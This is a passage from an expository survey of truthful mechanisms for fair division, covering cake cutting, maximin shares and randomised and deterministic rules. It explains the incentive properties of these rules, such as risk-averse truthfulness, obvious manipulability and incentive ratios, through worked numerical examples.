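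Babaioff and colleagues improve on this by starting from a universally truthful lottery. The agents take turns to pick one good each, and the last agent also gets everything left over. A random draw decides who starts. The outcomes are very unequal, but Babaioff and colleagues use only the probabilities with which each agent gets each good, and find a fairer set of outcomes with the same probabilities. Expected values don't change, so the new lottery is truthful in expectation. In every outcome, each agent gets at least

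1 / (Hₙ₋₁ + 2)

of their maximin share, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For two agents, a separate rule guarantees two thirds.

The rule for n agents uses only their rankings of the goods, and no method based on rankings can guarantee more than 1/Hₙ, even if everyone is honest. Babaioff and colleagues' rule uses slightly more information and has a guarantee on the order of 1/log log n, but it is only almost truthful. An honest agent's expected value is at least 1 − n^(−log n) times what they could expect from any lie.

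They conjectured that a rule that is exactly truthful in expectation could guarantee a constant fraction. In *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, Ma, Tao and Wang prove this with a fraction of one sixth. Each agent nominates their n − 1 favourite goods, and agent i gets good g with probability

1/n + (1/n if i nominates g) − (number of other agents who nominate g) / (n(n − 1)).

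Agent i's report affects only the middle term, which adds 1/n of the value of the goods they nominate, so it is best for them to nominate their true favourites. In the example with nineteen goods, agent 1 now gets each of the first nine with probability 0.2. That is 1.8 of those goods on average, so the lottery can give agent 1 at least one of them every time.

This rule gives agents a positive reason to report their favourites honestly, because nominating a less valuable good lowers their expected value. The choice of outcomes also depends on how much the agents say each good is worth. Those numbers don't affect an agent's expected value as long as they lead to the same nominations, so a risk-neutral agent is again indifferent about them.

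The table compares the guaranteed fractions of the maximin share.

| Agents | Equal probabilities | Babaioff and colleagues | Ma, Tao and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.207 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.139 | 0.167 |

With 32 or more agents, the constant guarantee is the best of the three. It also applies to a more demanding benchmark, the truncated proportional share, which is an agent's proportional share after capping the value of each good at that share. The rule is also envy-free before the draw.

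### Many goods with random values

Full envy-freeness is usually possible when there are many goods and the agents' values for them are random. Garg, Narayan and Shen (2025), in *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division*, give a rule that is truthful in expectation and whose probability of producing an envy-free allocation approaches 1 as the number of goods grows, provided there are at least on the order of n log n goods. Values must be independent across goods, but different agents' values for the same good may be correlated. Garg and colleagues also assume that no agent's average value is close to zero, and that any two agents' values for a good, each taken relative to that agent's own average, differ on average by at least a fixed amount.

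Halpern and colleagues show that the lottery can be unnecessary when values are random. They assume that each agent's value for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution. For two agents and any such distribution, there is a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy, is envy-free with a probability approaching 1, and achieves about 85.4 percent of the greatest possible expected total value as the number of goods grows. For some distributions, no dominant-strategy rule can achieve a higher percentage. With n agents, one dominant-strategy rule achieves about 74.5 percent, and another achieves half and is envy-free with a probability approaching 1.

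## Can a truthful rule give people more than an equal share?

Under the perfect-partition rule, an honest agent always gets exactly 1/n of the cake's value by their own measure. Suppose agent 1 wants only the left half of the cake and agent 2 wants only the right half. The rule splits both halves equally, so each agent gets half of what they want, plus a quarter of the cake that is useless to them. Giving each agent the half they want would give both of them the cake's full value by their own measure.

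A milder form of this waste occurs whenever tastes differ. Steinhaus remarked, and Dubins and Spanier later proved, that if at least two agents have different densities, some division gives every agent more than 1/n. *Fairer than Fair* (Jankó, Joó and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two siblings, a farmer and a coal factory owner, who inherit land that is partly fertile and partly suitable for mining.

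Two agents who value some piece of the cake differently can both get more than half. Suppose agent 1 values a piece X at 0.3 of the cake and agent 2 values it at 0.2. Agent 1 gets X and a third of every interval between breakpoints in the rest of the cake. Both agents value these thirds at a third of the rest, so agent 1's share is worth 0.3 + 0.7/3 ≈ 0.533 to agent 1. Agent 2 gets what is left, worth two thirds of 0.8, which is also about 0.533. The same method works for any piece the agents value differently, with some other fraction in place of a third. If both value the piece at more than half, the method starts from the rest of the cake instead.

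More agents can share in the gain. Suppose agents 1 and 2 could divide the whole cake so that each got 0.6. If agent 3 instead gets 40 percent of every interval, and agents 1 and 2 divide the remaining 60 percent in the same way, they get 0.36 each and agent 3 gets 0.4. All three then have more than a third, even if agent 3's tastes are identical to agent 1's.

### An offer that any agent can refuse

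A designer who computed such a division from the reports would give the agents a reason to misreport. Mossel and Tamuz avoid this with a rule that chooses the division without looking at the reports:

1. Fix a lottery in which every division of the cake into finitely many intervals with rational endpoints has a positive chance.
2. Draw a division C₁, …, Cₙ from the lottery and offer Cᵢ to agent i.
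3. If every agent's report puts the value of their own piece above 1/n, hand out the pieces.
4. Otherwise, use the perfect-partition rule.

For the agents who want opposite halves, the lottery might offer [0, 0.6) to agent 1 and [0.6, 1] to agent 2. They value these pieces at 1 and 0.8, so the rule allocates them. If the lottery offers agent 1 only [0, 0.2), which agent 1 values at 0.4, the rule uses a perfect partition instead.

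Each agent does best by reporting honestly. For any given offer, agent i's report cannot change Cᵢ. It can affect only whether agent i accepts and what the perfect partition is, and the partition has an expected value of 1/n to agent i whatever they report. If another agent refuses, agent i therefore expects 1/n in any case. If all the others accept, agent i can get either Vᵢ(Cᵢ) or an expected 1/n, and reporting honestly gives them the larger. This holds for every offer, so it also holds on average.

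An honest agent's expected value, when the others are honest too, is

1/n + Σ P(C) · (Vᵢ(Cᵢ) − 1/n),

where the sum runs over the divisions C that everyone accepts and P(C) is the chance of drawing C. Every term is positive. If two densities differ, there is at least one term, because some division gives everyone more than 1/n, and moving its cuts slightly to rational points keeps it that way.

An honest agent always gets at least 1/n, whatever the others report. But with three or more agents, the rule can cause envy, which a perfect partition prevents. For example, an agent may accept a piece worth 0.35 to them while another agent gets a piece that the first values at 0.6.

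With two agents, the rule also gives each a positive reason to be honest. Suppose agent 1 reports a false density. By the two-agent argument above, there is a piece X worth more than half under agent 1's true density and less than half under the false one. If agent 2 values X at less than half, the lottery may offer X to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2. Both would gain, but the false report causes the offer to be refused. If agent 2 values X at more than half, the lottery may offer agent 1 the rest of the cake, and the false report causes agent 1 to receive a piece they value at less than half. (If agent 2 values X at exactly half, a slight change to X gives one of these cases.) Every lie therefore lowers agent 1's expected value, though perhaps by very little.

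### Why the gain may be tiny

Mossel and Tamuz prove that the chance of a successful offer is positive, but they give no lower bound. The lottery has to cover infinitely many divisions, so most of them must be very unlikely. One valid lottery numbers the divisions and draws division k with probability 2^(−k). If the first division that suits everyone is number 1,000, the chance of success is below 10^(−300).

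A simpler lottery can do much better for particular tastes. It cuts the cake at a uniformly random point and tosses a coin to decide who is offered which side. The agents who want opposite halves both accept if agent 1 is offered the left side and the cut falls between 0.25 and 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time. Each then gets 0.875 on average, and 0.5 on average otherwise, so each agent's expected value is 0.25 × 0.875 + 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.594.

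But one cut is not always enough. Jankó and colleagues show that if all agents are hungry and each must get a single interval, a division that gives everyone more than 1/n exists only if two agents disagree about where the cake's value reaches some multiple of 1/n. With two agents, this means their halfway points must differ. If agent 1 values the cake uniformly and agent 2's density is 1.5 on the middle half and 0.5 elsewhere, both halfway points are at 0.5, so no single cut gives both agents more than half. With two cuts, agent 2 can get [0.27, 0.73), which they value at 0.69, and agent 1 can get the rest, which they value at 0.54.

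Finely mixed tastes are harder still. Suppose the cake is divided into 1,000 equal strips, and agent 1 wants only the odd-numbered ones and agent 2 only the even-numbered ones. Even if the lottery happens to use these strips and tosses a coin for each, each agent's expected value is only about 0.504, although both could get everything they want.

Redrawing until everybody accepts would remove the incentive to be honest, because an agent offered 0.6 could refuse in the hope of getting 0.9 on the next draw. Honesty is best only because refusing leads to a fallback worth 1/n.

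### Why a deterministic rule cannot do the same

Mossel and Tamuz prove that no truthful deterministic rule gives each agent 1/n when all reports are the same and more than 1/n whenever two reports differ. Their proof uses only two instances.

Suppose all n agents report the same density f. The rule gives them pieces C₁, …, Cₙ, each worth exactly 1/n under f. Now suppose agent 1 wants only C₁, while everyone else still has density f. Agent 1 could get all of C₁ by reporting f, so a truthful rule must also give agent 1 all of C₁ for reporting honestly. The other n − 1 agents then share the rest of the cake, which each of them values at (n − 1)/n, so they can't all get more than 1/n.

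For two agents, the theorem of Bu and colleagues rules this out, because no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee both of them even half. The argument of Mossel and Tamuz works for any number of agents, and a small change extends it to hungry agents. If f is uniform and agent 1 values C₁ highly and the rest of the good only a little, any share worth as much to agent 1 as C₁ is at least as long as C₁, so the others again have too little left for each to get more than an equal share.

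### Taking turns to choose

Aziz and Ye describe another randomised rule, constrained serial dictatorship, in *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations*. In a serial dictatorship, the agents choose in turn and each takes whatever they like. A hungry agent who went first would take the whole cake, so Aziz and Ye limit each agent to a total length of 1/n. Their rule then averages over all the possible orders:

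1. For every order of the agents, let each in turn take the most valuable length of 1/n from what remains, according to their report.
2. For every interval, work out the fraction of orders in which each agent gets it.
3. Give each agent that fraction of the interval, starting at a random point and continuing from the left end on reaching the right end.

Suppose agent 1's density is 1.6 on the left half and 0.4 on the right half, and agent 2's is 1.5 on the middle half and 0.5 elsewhere.

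| Part of the cake | Agent 1 chooses first | Agent 2 chooses first | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25) | agent 1 | agent 1 | all to agent 1 |
| [0.25, 0.5) | agent 1 | agent 2 | half each |
| [0.5, 0.75) | agent 2 | agent 2 | all to agent 2 |
| [0.75, 1] | agent 2 | agent 1 | half each |

Agent 1's share is worth 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65 to them, and agent 2's is worth 0.1875 + 0.375 + 0.0625 = 0.625. If the agents' favourite lengths of 1/n don't overlap, everyone gets their favourite, so the agents who want opposite halves each get everything they want.

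The rule is truthful in expectation because each point of an interval goes to an agent with the probability that step 2 gives. An agent's expected value is therefore the average, over all orders, of what they take on their turn. Their report can't affect what earlier agents have taken, so they do best by asking for what they really value most. The starting point must be random, because the hidden-breakpoint lie works again if the positions are fixed.

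An honest agent also gets at least 1/n for certain. If we order the cake from the agent's favourite parts to their least favourite, we can cut it in that order into n slices of length 1/n. When the agent chooses k-th, the others have taken a total length of only (k − 1)/n, so the agent can get at least the value of their k-th best slice. The agent is equally often in each position, so the average value they get is at least the average value of the n slices, which is 1/n.

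This argument uses only the order in which the agent ranks the parts of the cake, so the guarantee still holds if agents know which parts they prefer but are unsure by how much. But the rule can miss gains that the offer rule would occasionally produce. For example, if agent 1's density is 1.6 on the left half and 0.4 on the right, and agent 2's is 1.2 and 0.8, both choose the left half first and each ends up with exactly 0.5, although their tastes differ.

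Aziz and Ye also point out that two agents can sometimes both gain by lying together, that an agent may envy another when there are three or more agents, and that the rule may have to go through n! orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten agents. The rule isn't efficient either. In the example in the table, agent 1 could trade their eighth of the cake in [0.75, 1] for a length of 0.035 from agent 2's part of [0.25, 0.5). Agent 1 would gain 0.006 and agent 2 would gain 0.01.

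### Efficiency conflicts with any guaranteed share

If a deterministic truthful rule guarantees every agent some positive share, however small, it must sometimes leave such trades to make. Bu and colleagues prove that this holds even when all densities rise from left to right, where truthful envy-free rules do exist.

Suppose a truthful and efficient rule for two agents guarantees each of them at least a fraction c of the cake's value.

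1. Both agents value the cake uniformly. Let X = [s, 1] be the last unbroken stretch that goes to one agent, say agent 2, and let Y be everything to the left of it. Agent 1 gets something, so Y has positive length.
2. Agent 2 now wants only X, and agent 1 is unchanged. Efficiency gives all of Y to agent 1. Agent 2 could get X by reporting a uniform density, so a truthful rule gives them X. Agent 1 therefore gets exactly Y.
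3. Agent 2 still wants only X. Agent 1 now has a density of 1 on X and a tiny density ε on Y. Efficiency again gives Y to agent 1, but Y is now worth less than c of the total to them. The rule must add some of X.

In the second instance, agent 1 could report the density from the third and get Y plus some of X, so the rule is not truthful. With s = 0.5 and a guarantee of just 1 percent, ε = 0.01 is small enough, because Y is then worth 0.005 out of 0.505. The mirror image of the proof works for densities that fall from left to right.

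Menon and Larson's earlier proof for non-wasteful rules has the same structure, but its agents may want scattered pieces. Here, the boundary at s is the only breakpoint in the three instances. Bu and colleagues note that their proof also requires only non-wastefulness, not full efficiency.

### Efficient rules for goods with known boundaries

The conflict also arises for homogeneous goods. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*, review the results for two agents, which cover successively narrower classes of preferences.

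| Result | Preferences the rule must handle | Conclusion about truthful, efficient rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz, 1972 | Classical preferences | They can't always leave both agents at least as well off as they started |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, 1979 | Monotone and strictly convex | One fixed agent gets everything |
| Zhou, 1991 | Monotone, strictly convex and continuous (classical) | One fixed agent gets everything |
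| Schummer, 1996 | Linear | One fixed agent gets everything |

An agent's preferences are monotone if they prefer more of each good, and strictly convex if they prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either bundle. Preferences are linear if the agent adds up the values of the goods, as the farmers who share fuel and harvester time do. If equal shares are the starting point, Hurwicz's theorem already shows that no truthful and efficient rule always leaves both agents at least as well off as an equal split.

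For larger groups, Zhou conjectured that a truthful efficient rule must always leave the same agent with nothing, but Kato and Ohseto found a counterexample in 2002. In 2003, Serizawa and Weymark proved the weaker result that no truthful efficient rule can guarantee every agent a bundle above any fixed minimum size.

Randomisation doesn't help if efficiency applies to the expected shares. In *Efficient Mechanisms without Money*, Garg and Psomas (2022) consider two agents with additive values, which may be zero, and at least two goods, which are either divisible or indivisible and allocated by lottery. Every truthful and efficient rule in this setting gives one fixed agent everything that agent wants.

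The main step of the proof uses two goods, A and B. Suppose agent 1 gets a fraction α ≥ 1/2 of A when both agents want only A. This fraction can't depend on how much each agent values A, or an agent could get more by misreporting that value. It also stays the same if one agent wants B too, since that agent gets all of B whatever positive value they report. Let ε be a small positive number, and write an agent's values for A and B as a pair.

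- Agent 1 has (ε, 1) and agent 2 has (1, ε). Efficiency rules out agent 1 holding some of A while agent 2 holds some of B, as they would swap. If agent 1 held none of A, an agent 2 who wanted only A would lie to get all of it. So agent 1 gets all of B, and agent 2 gets 1 − α of A.
- Agent 1 has (1, ε) and agent 2 has (ε, 1). Efficiency now gives either all of B to agent 2 or all of A to agent 1. In the former case, agent 1 gets exactly α of A.

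Suppose the former case holds. Agent 1 in the second situation and agent 2 in the first could each report (ε, 1) instead, and both lies lead to the same reports. After lying, their shares would together make up all of A and B, which is worth 1 + ε to agents with values (1, ε). Honest reports give them α and 1 − α, a total of only 1, so at least one of them gains by lying. A truthful rule must therefore give agent 1 all of A in the second situation. An agent 1 who wanted only A could then get all of it by claiming a small interest in B, so α must be 1. Agent 1 therefore always gets all of the contested good, and Garg and Psomas extend this result to all reports and any number of goods.

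The result also limits rules for cakes, because a cake made of two known halves, each of which every agent values uniformly, is equivalent to two divisible goods. It still allows a lottery to be efficient in every outcome. For example, giving all the goods to one of two agents at random is truthful, and if both agents want every good, no later trade can benefit both. But before the draw, each agent expects half of every good, and if their tastes differ, both would prefer some other division.

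However, a truthful rule can give agents more than an equal share when they need goods in fixed proportions (Leontief preferences), as a computing job needs processors and memory. Suppose agent 1, alone on a cluster, would use all the processors and 40 percent of the memory, and agent 2 would use 20 percent of the processors and all the memory. The standard rule, Dominant Resource Fairness, lets each agent do the same fraction x of the work they could do alone and makes x as large as possible (Lou and Luo 2026, *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*). Here memory runs out first, at x = 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71, whereas an equal split would let each agent do only half.

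This rule is efficient, envy-free and truthful. To do more work by lying, agent 1 would have to raise the common fraction x. Agent 2 would then get more memory and agent 1 would need more, but all of it was already in use. However, Lou and Luo prove that with m ≥ 3 resources, any truthful rule that always gives everyone at least the value of an equal split can complete close to m times less total work than the best fair allocation, even if the rule is randomised.

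### Keeping only a fraction of an efficient share

For additive values, Cole and colleagues give up efficiency but start from an efficient allocation. Their Partial Allocation rule first finds the allocation x* that maximises the product of the agents' values. It then finds, for each agent i, the allocation x*₋ᵢ that would maximise the product of the others' values if agent i were absent. Agent i keeps only a fraction

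fᵢ = ∏ vⱼ(x*) / ∏ vⱼ(x*₋ᵢ), with both products over all agents j other than i,

of each good that x* gives them, and the rule throws the rest away.

Agent i's final value is fᵢ · vᵢ(x*), which equals the product of everyone's values under x* divided by a number that agent i can't influence. If agent i is honest, the rule maximises this product. Lying therefore can't increase agent i's final value, so the rule is truthful. The more an agent's presence reduces the others' values, the larger the fraction of its share the rule discards.

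In the farmers' example, agent 1 values the fuel at 30 and the harvester time at 70, while agent 2 values them at 60 and 40. The product of their values is largest when agent 1 gets all the harvester time, worth 70, and agent 2 gets all the fuel, worth 60. Without agent 1, agent 2 would get everything, worth 100, so agent 1 keeps 60/100 of the harvester time, or six hours. By the same calculation, agent 2 keeps 70/100 of the fuel, or 70 litres. Each share is worth 42 to its owner, less than the 50 they would get from an equal split.

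The rule guarantees each agent a fraction of their value under x*, rather than of the whole. When the rule moves from x* to any other allocation, the agents' percentage gains and losses can't add up to a net gain, because x* maximises the product. If agent i leaves, they lose 100 percent, so the others gain at most 100 percent between them. The product of the others' values grows most if they share this gain equally, so

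fᵢ ≥ (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(−(n − 1)).

This is 1/2 for two agents and 4/9 for three, and it falls towards 1/e ≈ 0.368 as the number of agents grows. The bound is reached with a single good. Two agents would each get half of it under x*, but each keeps only half of that share, so the rule discards half the good. Cole and colleagues also prove that the shares are envy-free when values are additive.

No truthful rule can guarantee everybody more than (n + 1)/(2n) of their value under x*, which is 3/4 for two agents. Suppose each of two agents has one favourite good worth 1 to them, and both value a large collection of small goods at 1 in total. Under x*, each gets their favourite and half the small goods, worth about 1.5. If one agent reports their favourite as just another small good, x* gives them nearly everything except the other agent's favourite. A rule that guarantees a fraction r of x* must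 then give the liar at least r of some good, and that good can be their favourite. The liar gets about r of their favourite and r of the small goods, worth 2r. Since the rule is truthful, both agents must get at least 2r by being honest. They can't both get more than 1.5, so r is at most 3/4.

With two agents, and each agent's values scaled to add up to 1, the Partial Allocation rule gives both the same value, the product M of their values under x*. It therefore beats equal splitting when M is above one half. For example, if agent 1 values one good at p ≥ 1/2 and the other at 1 − p, and agent 2 has the opposite values, then M = p², so the rule beats equal splitting when p is above 1/√2, or about 0.707.

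| p | Each takes their favourite | Partial Allocation | Equal splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

A designer can use Partial Allocation when M is above one half and split equally otherwise. This combination is still truthful because an honest agent gets the larger of M and 0.5, while an agent who lies gets either 0.5 or a product no larger than M. Each agent is guaranteed at least half, and both get more when their tastes differ enough.

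The combination also works for two agents with piecewise-constant densities who share a cake, if the rule treats the intervals between reported breakpoints as goods and takes each agent's part of an interval from a random position. An agent who hides a breakpoint then gets, on average, the same fraction of the cake on both sides of it. The rule could already have chosen that division after an honest report, so the lie can't raise the agent's expected value. The agents who want opposite halves each get all of the half they want, because M is 1. In the example for constrained serial dictatorship, M is only about 0.42, so the rule splits every interval equally and each agent gets 0.5, less than the 0.65 and 0.625 they get by taking turns.

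## What incentive guarantees can a deterministic fair rule still offer?

If a deterministic rule guarantees each of two agents half the cake, an agent can sometimes gain by lying. The designer can still try to discourage lying, for instance by making every lie risky for an agent who doesn't know what the others will report.

Game theorists often weaken dominant strategies to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. Bu and colleagues prove that this makes no difference for a cake, because any report could be honest. If agent 1 can gain by lying when the others make certain reports, agent 1 can also gain by lying in a group where those reports are honest. A rule that makes honesty an equilibrium for every possible group is therefore truthful, and the impossibility theorem rules it out.

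Another standard approach is to assume that each agent assigns a probability distribution to the others' tastes. For example, a bidder in an auction might suppose that a rival's value for a painting is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Bu and colleagues see no natural distribution of this kind over piecewise-constant densities. They and others have instead looked for guarantees that assume an agent knows nothing about the other reports.

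### Lies that need no information

Each property in the table excludes certain lies.

| Property of the rule | Lies that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Maximin strategy-proof | Lies that gain whatever the others report |
| Risk-averse truthful | Lies that sometimes gain and never lose |
| Proportionally risk-averse truthful | Lies that sometimes gain and never leave the liar with less than 1/n |
| Not obviously manipulable | Lies with a better best case or a better worst case than honesty |
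| Truthful | Lies that ever gain |

Brams, Jones and Klamler proposed maximin strategy-proofness in 2006, and Bu and colleagues proposed the two risk-averse properties. Troyan and Morrill introduced the idea of an obvious manipulation, which Ortega and Segal-Halevi adapted to cakes in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*. Proportional risk-averse truthfulness also requires the rule to be proportional.

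For proportional rules, the properties in the table get stronger from top to bottom, except for non-obvious manipulability, which doesn't fit into the order. A lie that always benefits the liar also sometimes benefits them and never hurts them. A lie that never hurts the liar leaves them with at least what they would have got by being honest, which is at least 1/n.

Chen and colleagues call maximin strategy-proofness "strikingly weak". Every proportional rule that collects sealed reports satisfies it, because the other agents might all share agent 1's density. The rule then gives each of them at least 1/n of the cake by that density, which leaves at most 1/n for agent 1 whatever agent 1 reports, so no lie benefits agent 1 in every case. Even the rule that splits every interval in a fixed order satisfies the property, although an agent can hide a breakpoint under that rule without risk.

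Risk-averse truthfulness rules out the hidden-breakpoint lie. The proportional version also deters people who insist only on keeping a fair share and don't mind getting less than they would by being honest.

Non-obvious manipulability takes into account how hard it is to find a useful lie. Troyan and Morrill assume that people can identify the best and worst possible outcomes but can't easily weigh up those in between. The test therefore compares the best outcome from lying with the best outcome from honesty, even if the two depend on different reports by the other participants.

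### Testing the classical procedures

In the moving-knife procedure of Dubins and Spanier, a knife moves across the cake from the left. The first agent to call out takes the piece to the left of the knife, which they value at 1/n of the cake, and the others continue with the rest. In the Even–Paz procedure, the group is to be split into two halves, and each agent marks the point that divides the cake's value in proportion to the sizes of those halves. The rule cuts at the median mark. Agents whose marks are to the left share the left part, the others share the right part, and the procedure repeats within each half. The table covers versions in which agents submit complete reports at the start.

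| Rule | Risk-averse truthful | Proportionally risk-averse truthful | Not obviously manipulable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | yes | yes | no |
| Moving knife | no | no | yes |
| Even–Paz, hungry agents | yes | no | yes |
| Interval splitting in a fixed order | no | no | no |

Cut-and-choose was the model for the risk-averse properties, since a dishonest cutter risks getting less than half. But an honest cutter always gets exactly half, while a cutter with a uniform density who cuts at 0.4 gets 0.6 if the chooser prefers the left piece. This lie is an obvious manipulation in Troyan and Morrill's sense because its best case is better than the best case for honesty.

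The moving knife allows a lie that carries no risk. Suppose that agent 1, one of three agents, values the cake uniformly but reports a density of 1.5 on the first sixth, 0.5 on the second sixth and 1 on the rest. Any interval worth a third by this false density is at least a third long, so agent 1 is still sure of a fair share. If agent 2 wants only the first third of the cake and agent 3 wants only the rest, agent 2 takes [0, 0.111). Agent 1 would then get [0.111, 0.444), worth a third, by reporting honestly, but gets [0.111, 0.5), worth 0.389, with the false report. When an honest agent 1 would have been the last to get a piece, the lie changes nothing, because the false marks are never to the left of the true ones.

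Under Even–Paz, agents can tell a similar lie and still get at least 1/n, but they may end up with less than if they had been honest. In Bu and colleagues' five-agent example, the gain from lying is less than one percent of the cake.

Both procedures pass the test for obvious manipulations because an honest agent's best case is nearly the whole cake, which they get when everyone else wants only a sliver at the left end. Ortega and Segal-Halevi show that the moving knife fails the same test if agents watch the knife. Once it reaches an agent's mark without anyone calling out, that agent knows that an honest call gives them exactly 1/n, while waiting a little longer could give them more. The two versions give honest agents the same pieces, but in the live version agents learn something about the others' tastes before they have to act.

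What the rule asks also matters when agents answer in rounds. Suppose five agents share a cake, agent 1 values it uniformly, and another agent leaves with [0, 0.1). If the rule then asks agent 1 to mark off a fifth of the original cake, an honest mark at 0.3 secures only 0.2. A mark at 0.325 secures a quarter of the remaining cake, or 0.225, so it is an obvious lie. Ortega and Segal-Halevi fix this with a rule called "leftmost leaves", which always asks for an equal share of the remaining cake and collects the marks simultaneously.

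With sealed reports, no rule that is both proportional and Pareto-efficient is obviously manipulable. If everyone else shares agent 1's density, no lie can get agent 1 more than 1/n, which honesty already guarantees, so lying can't improve the worst case. If everyone else values only a sliver, an efficient rule gives an honest agent 1 almost everything, so lying can't improve the best case either. The rule that maximises the product of the agents' values is efficient and envy-free, so it is not obviously manipulable. However, a rule can meet this standard and still allow risk-free lies like the one under the moving knife, because the standard concerns only the best and worst cases.

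### Rotating the order

Bu and colleagues repair the interval-splitting rule by changing which piece each agent gets. The rule still cuts the cake at every reported breakpoint and splits each interval into n equal lengths, but each agent's position now shifts by one from each interval to the next. With two agents, agent 1 gets the left half of the first interval, the right half of the second, the left half of the third, and so on.

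Take the agent who gained from hiding a breakpoint under the fixed order. Agent 1's density is 1 on the left half of the cake and 0.5 on the right, and honesty gives them 0.375, half of their total. If agent 1 reports a uniform density and agent 2 reports a single breakpoint at b, agent 1 gets the left half of [0, b) and the right half of [b, 1]. These pieces are worth

0.25 + 0.25b

to agent 1. If b = 0.8, the lie brings 0.45, but if b = 0.2, it brings only 0.3, which is 40 percent of agent 1's total. If agent 1 thinks that b is equally likely to be anywhere on the cake, the lie averages 0.375, exactly what honesty guarantees.

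Every lie that can gain carries this kind of risk. As under the fixed order, a lie that only adds false breakpoints achieves nothing. Any other lie hides a true breakpoint t. Suppose the density rises there from p to q, and choose a small ε so that agent 1 has no other true or reported breakpoint in or at the ends of the interval

[t − ε, t + (n − 1)ε).

The others might report breakpoints at both ends of this interval and none inside it. They might also report all of agent 1's other true breakpoints, and enough extra ones further left to make agent 1 first in line on this interval. Agent 1 then gets [t − ε, t), the cheapest part, and falls short of 1/n of the interval's value by

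ε · (n − 1)(q − p) / n.

Agent 1 gets exactly 1/n of the value of the rest of the cake, so their total is below a fair share. If the density falls at t, we use the mirror-image construction, in which agent 1 gets the last piece of an interval that lies mostly to the left of t.

The rule is therefore envy-free and proportionally risk-averse truthful, but it is obviously manipulable. If agent 1 wants only the first 1/n of the cake, an honest report always gets them 1/n of the part they want. If they instead report a uniform density and the only breakpoint in the others' reports is near the right end, they get almost all of the part they want. Any rule that gives honest agents exactly 1/n in every case has the same problem, because any lie that ever gets an agent more than 1/n has a better best case than honesty.

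For hungry agents, another of Bu and colleagues' rules satisfies all the weaker properties and gives each agent one interval. For each agent, it uses their report to divide the cake into n slices that are each worth 1/n to them. In round j, it cuts at the leftmost point where a remaining agent's j-th slice ends, and gives that agent the piece between the previous cut and this one. Because the agent was still in the game after round j − 1, the previous cut was no further right than the start of their j-th slice, so they get at least that whole slice. An agent who moves one of their points to the left may get a piece that ends too soon. If they move it to the right, someone else may cut just before it and leave too little for the remaining rounds. However, the rule guarantees only proportionality, and with three or more agents it can leave some of them envious.

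### How many reports must a liar know?

An agent often knows what some of the others will report, such as a sibling or a colleague, but not all of them. Hartman and colleagues measure how many reports an agent must know to lie safely. A rule's degree of truthfulness is the smallest number k such that an agent who knows the reports of some k others may find a lie that sometimes gains and never loses, whatever the remaining agents report. If no such number exists, as with any truthful rule, the degree is n. A rule is risk-averse truthful exactly when its degree is at least 1.

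| Rule for a cake | Degree |
|---|---|
| Maximise the sum of reported values | 0 |
| Interval splitting in a fixed order | 0 |
| The same sum, with each report scaled to a total of 1 (three or more agents) | 1 |
| Leftmost leaves, and the single-interval rule of Bu and colleagues | 1 |
| Interval splitting in a rotating order | n − 1 |

By the impossibility theorem, a rule that is proportional for every number of agents cannot have degree n for every n, so the best it can achieve is n − 1. The rotating order reaches this degree because a single unknown agent can shift everyone's position by reporting a few more breakpoints. With two agents, cut-and-choose also has degree 1, since the cutter needs to know only the chooser's report.

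Hartman and colleagues also found a proportional and Pareto-efficient rule with degree n − 1. The rule puts the agents in a queue and picks the proportional allocation that is best for the agent at the front, breaking ties in favour of the next agent, and so on. The order of the queue is computed from the reports, and any change to agent 1's report can turn any order into any other, depending on the scale of another agent's numbers. That scale doesn't reflect tastes, because an agent who reports densities of 1 and 2 wants the same pieces as one who reports 10 and 20. A liar who doesn't know one of the reports might therefore drop from the front of the queue to the back. This would hurt them, because the agent at the front gets more than 1/n whenever somebody else has different tastes.

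In practice, the arbitrary scale of the reports acts as a lottery, but someone who sees all the other reports can still work out which lie puts them first.

The degree counts how many agents' reports a liar must know. It can make a rule look worse than it is, because a rule has degree 1 if knowing a single report is enough in even one unusual case. It can also make a rule look better than it is, because an agent who has only a rough idea of everybody's breakpoints counts as knowing nothing, although that may be enough to make a lie a good bet.

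### How much can a lie gain?

Instead of asking when a lie is safe, one can ask how much it could gain. The incentive ratio of a rule is the smallest number R such that no agent can ever multiply their value by more than R by lying. A truthful rule has a ratio of 1. Huang and colleagues list three well-known rules with a ratio of 2:

- Maximum Nash welfare, for homogeneous divisible goods, maximises the product of the agents' values.
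- Probabilistic serial, also for homogeneous divisible goods, has all agents eat their favourite remaining good at the same speed.
- Round-robin, for indivisible goods, has agents take turns to pick one good each.

None of these results covers a cake, where agents can also change the list of goods by lying about their breakpoints. With two agents, a ratio of 2 would be a weak guarantee because any proportional rule achieves it. Honesty gives an agent at least half of the cake's value, and no lie can get them more than all of it. With n agents, the same reasoning gives n. The rotating-order rule reaches this bound, since an agent who wants only the first 1/n of the cake can raise their share from 1/n to almost everything by lying. A rule can therefore make every lie risky and still let a successful one gain an agent a lot.

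Bu and colleagues find a bound on the gain from lying unconvincing as a guarantee, because an agent who can increase their value by 50 percent will still lie, and once several agents lie, nobody can predict the outcome. Huang and colleagues reply that the ratio measures the gain of a liar who knows every other report and can solve a difficult optimisation problem. People rarely can, so in their view a ratio of 2 keeps the temptation to lie reasonably small.

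Agents who lie together can gain more than an agent who lies alone. Huang and colleagues prove that under maximum Nash welfare, no coalition can more than double every member's value, although one member of a coalition of c agents can gain by a factor of up to c + 1 without any other member losing. Under probabilistic serial, all c members can gain by factors approaching c + 1 at once. Under round-robin, one member's gain is unbounded even when only two agents cooperate.

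### Agents with identical tastes

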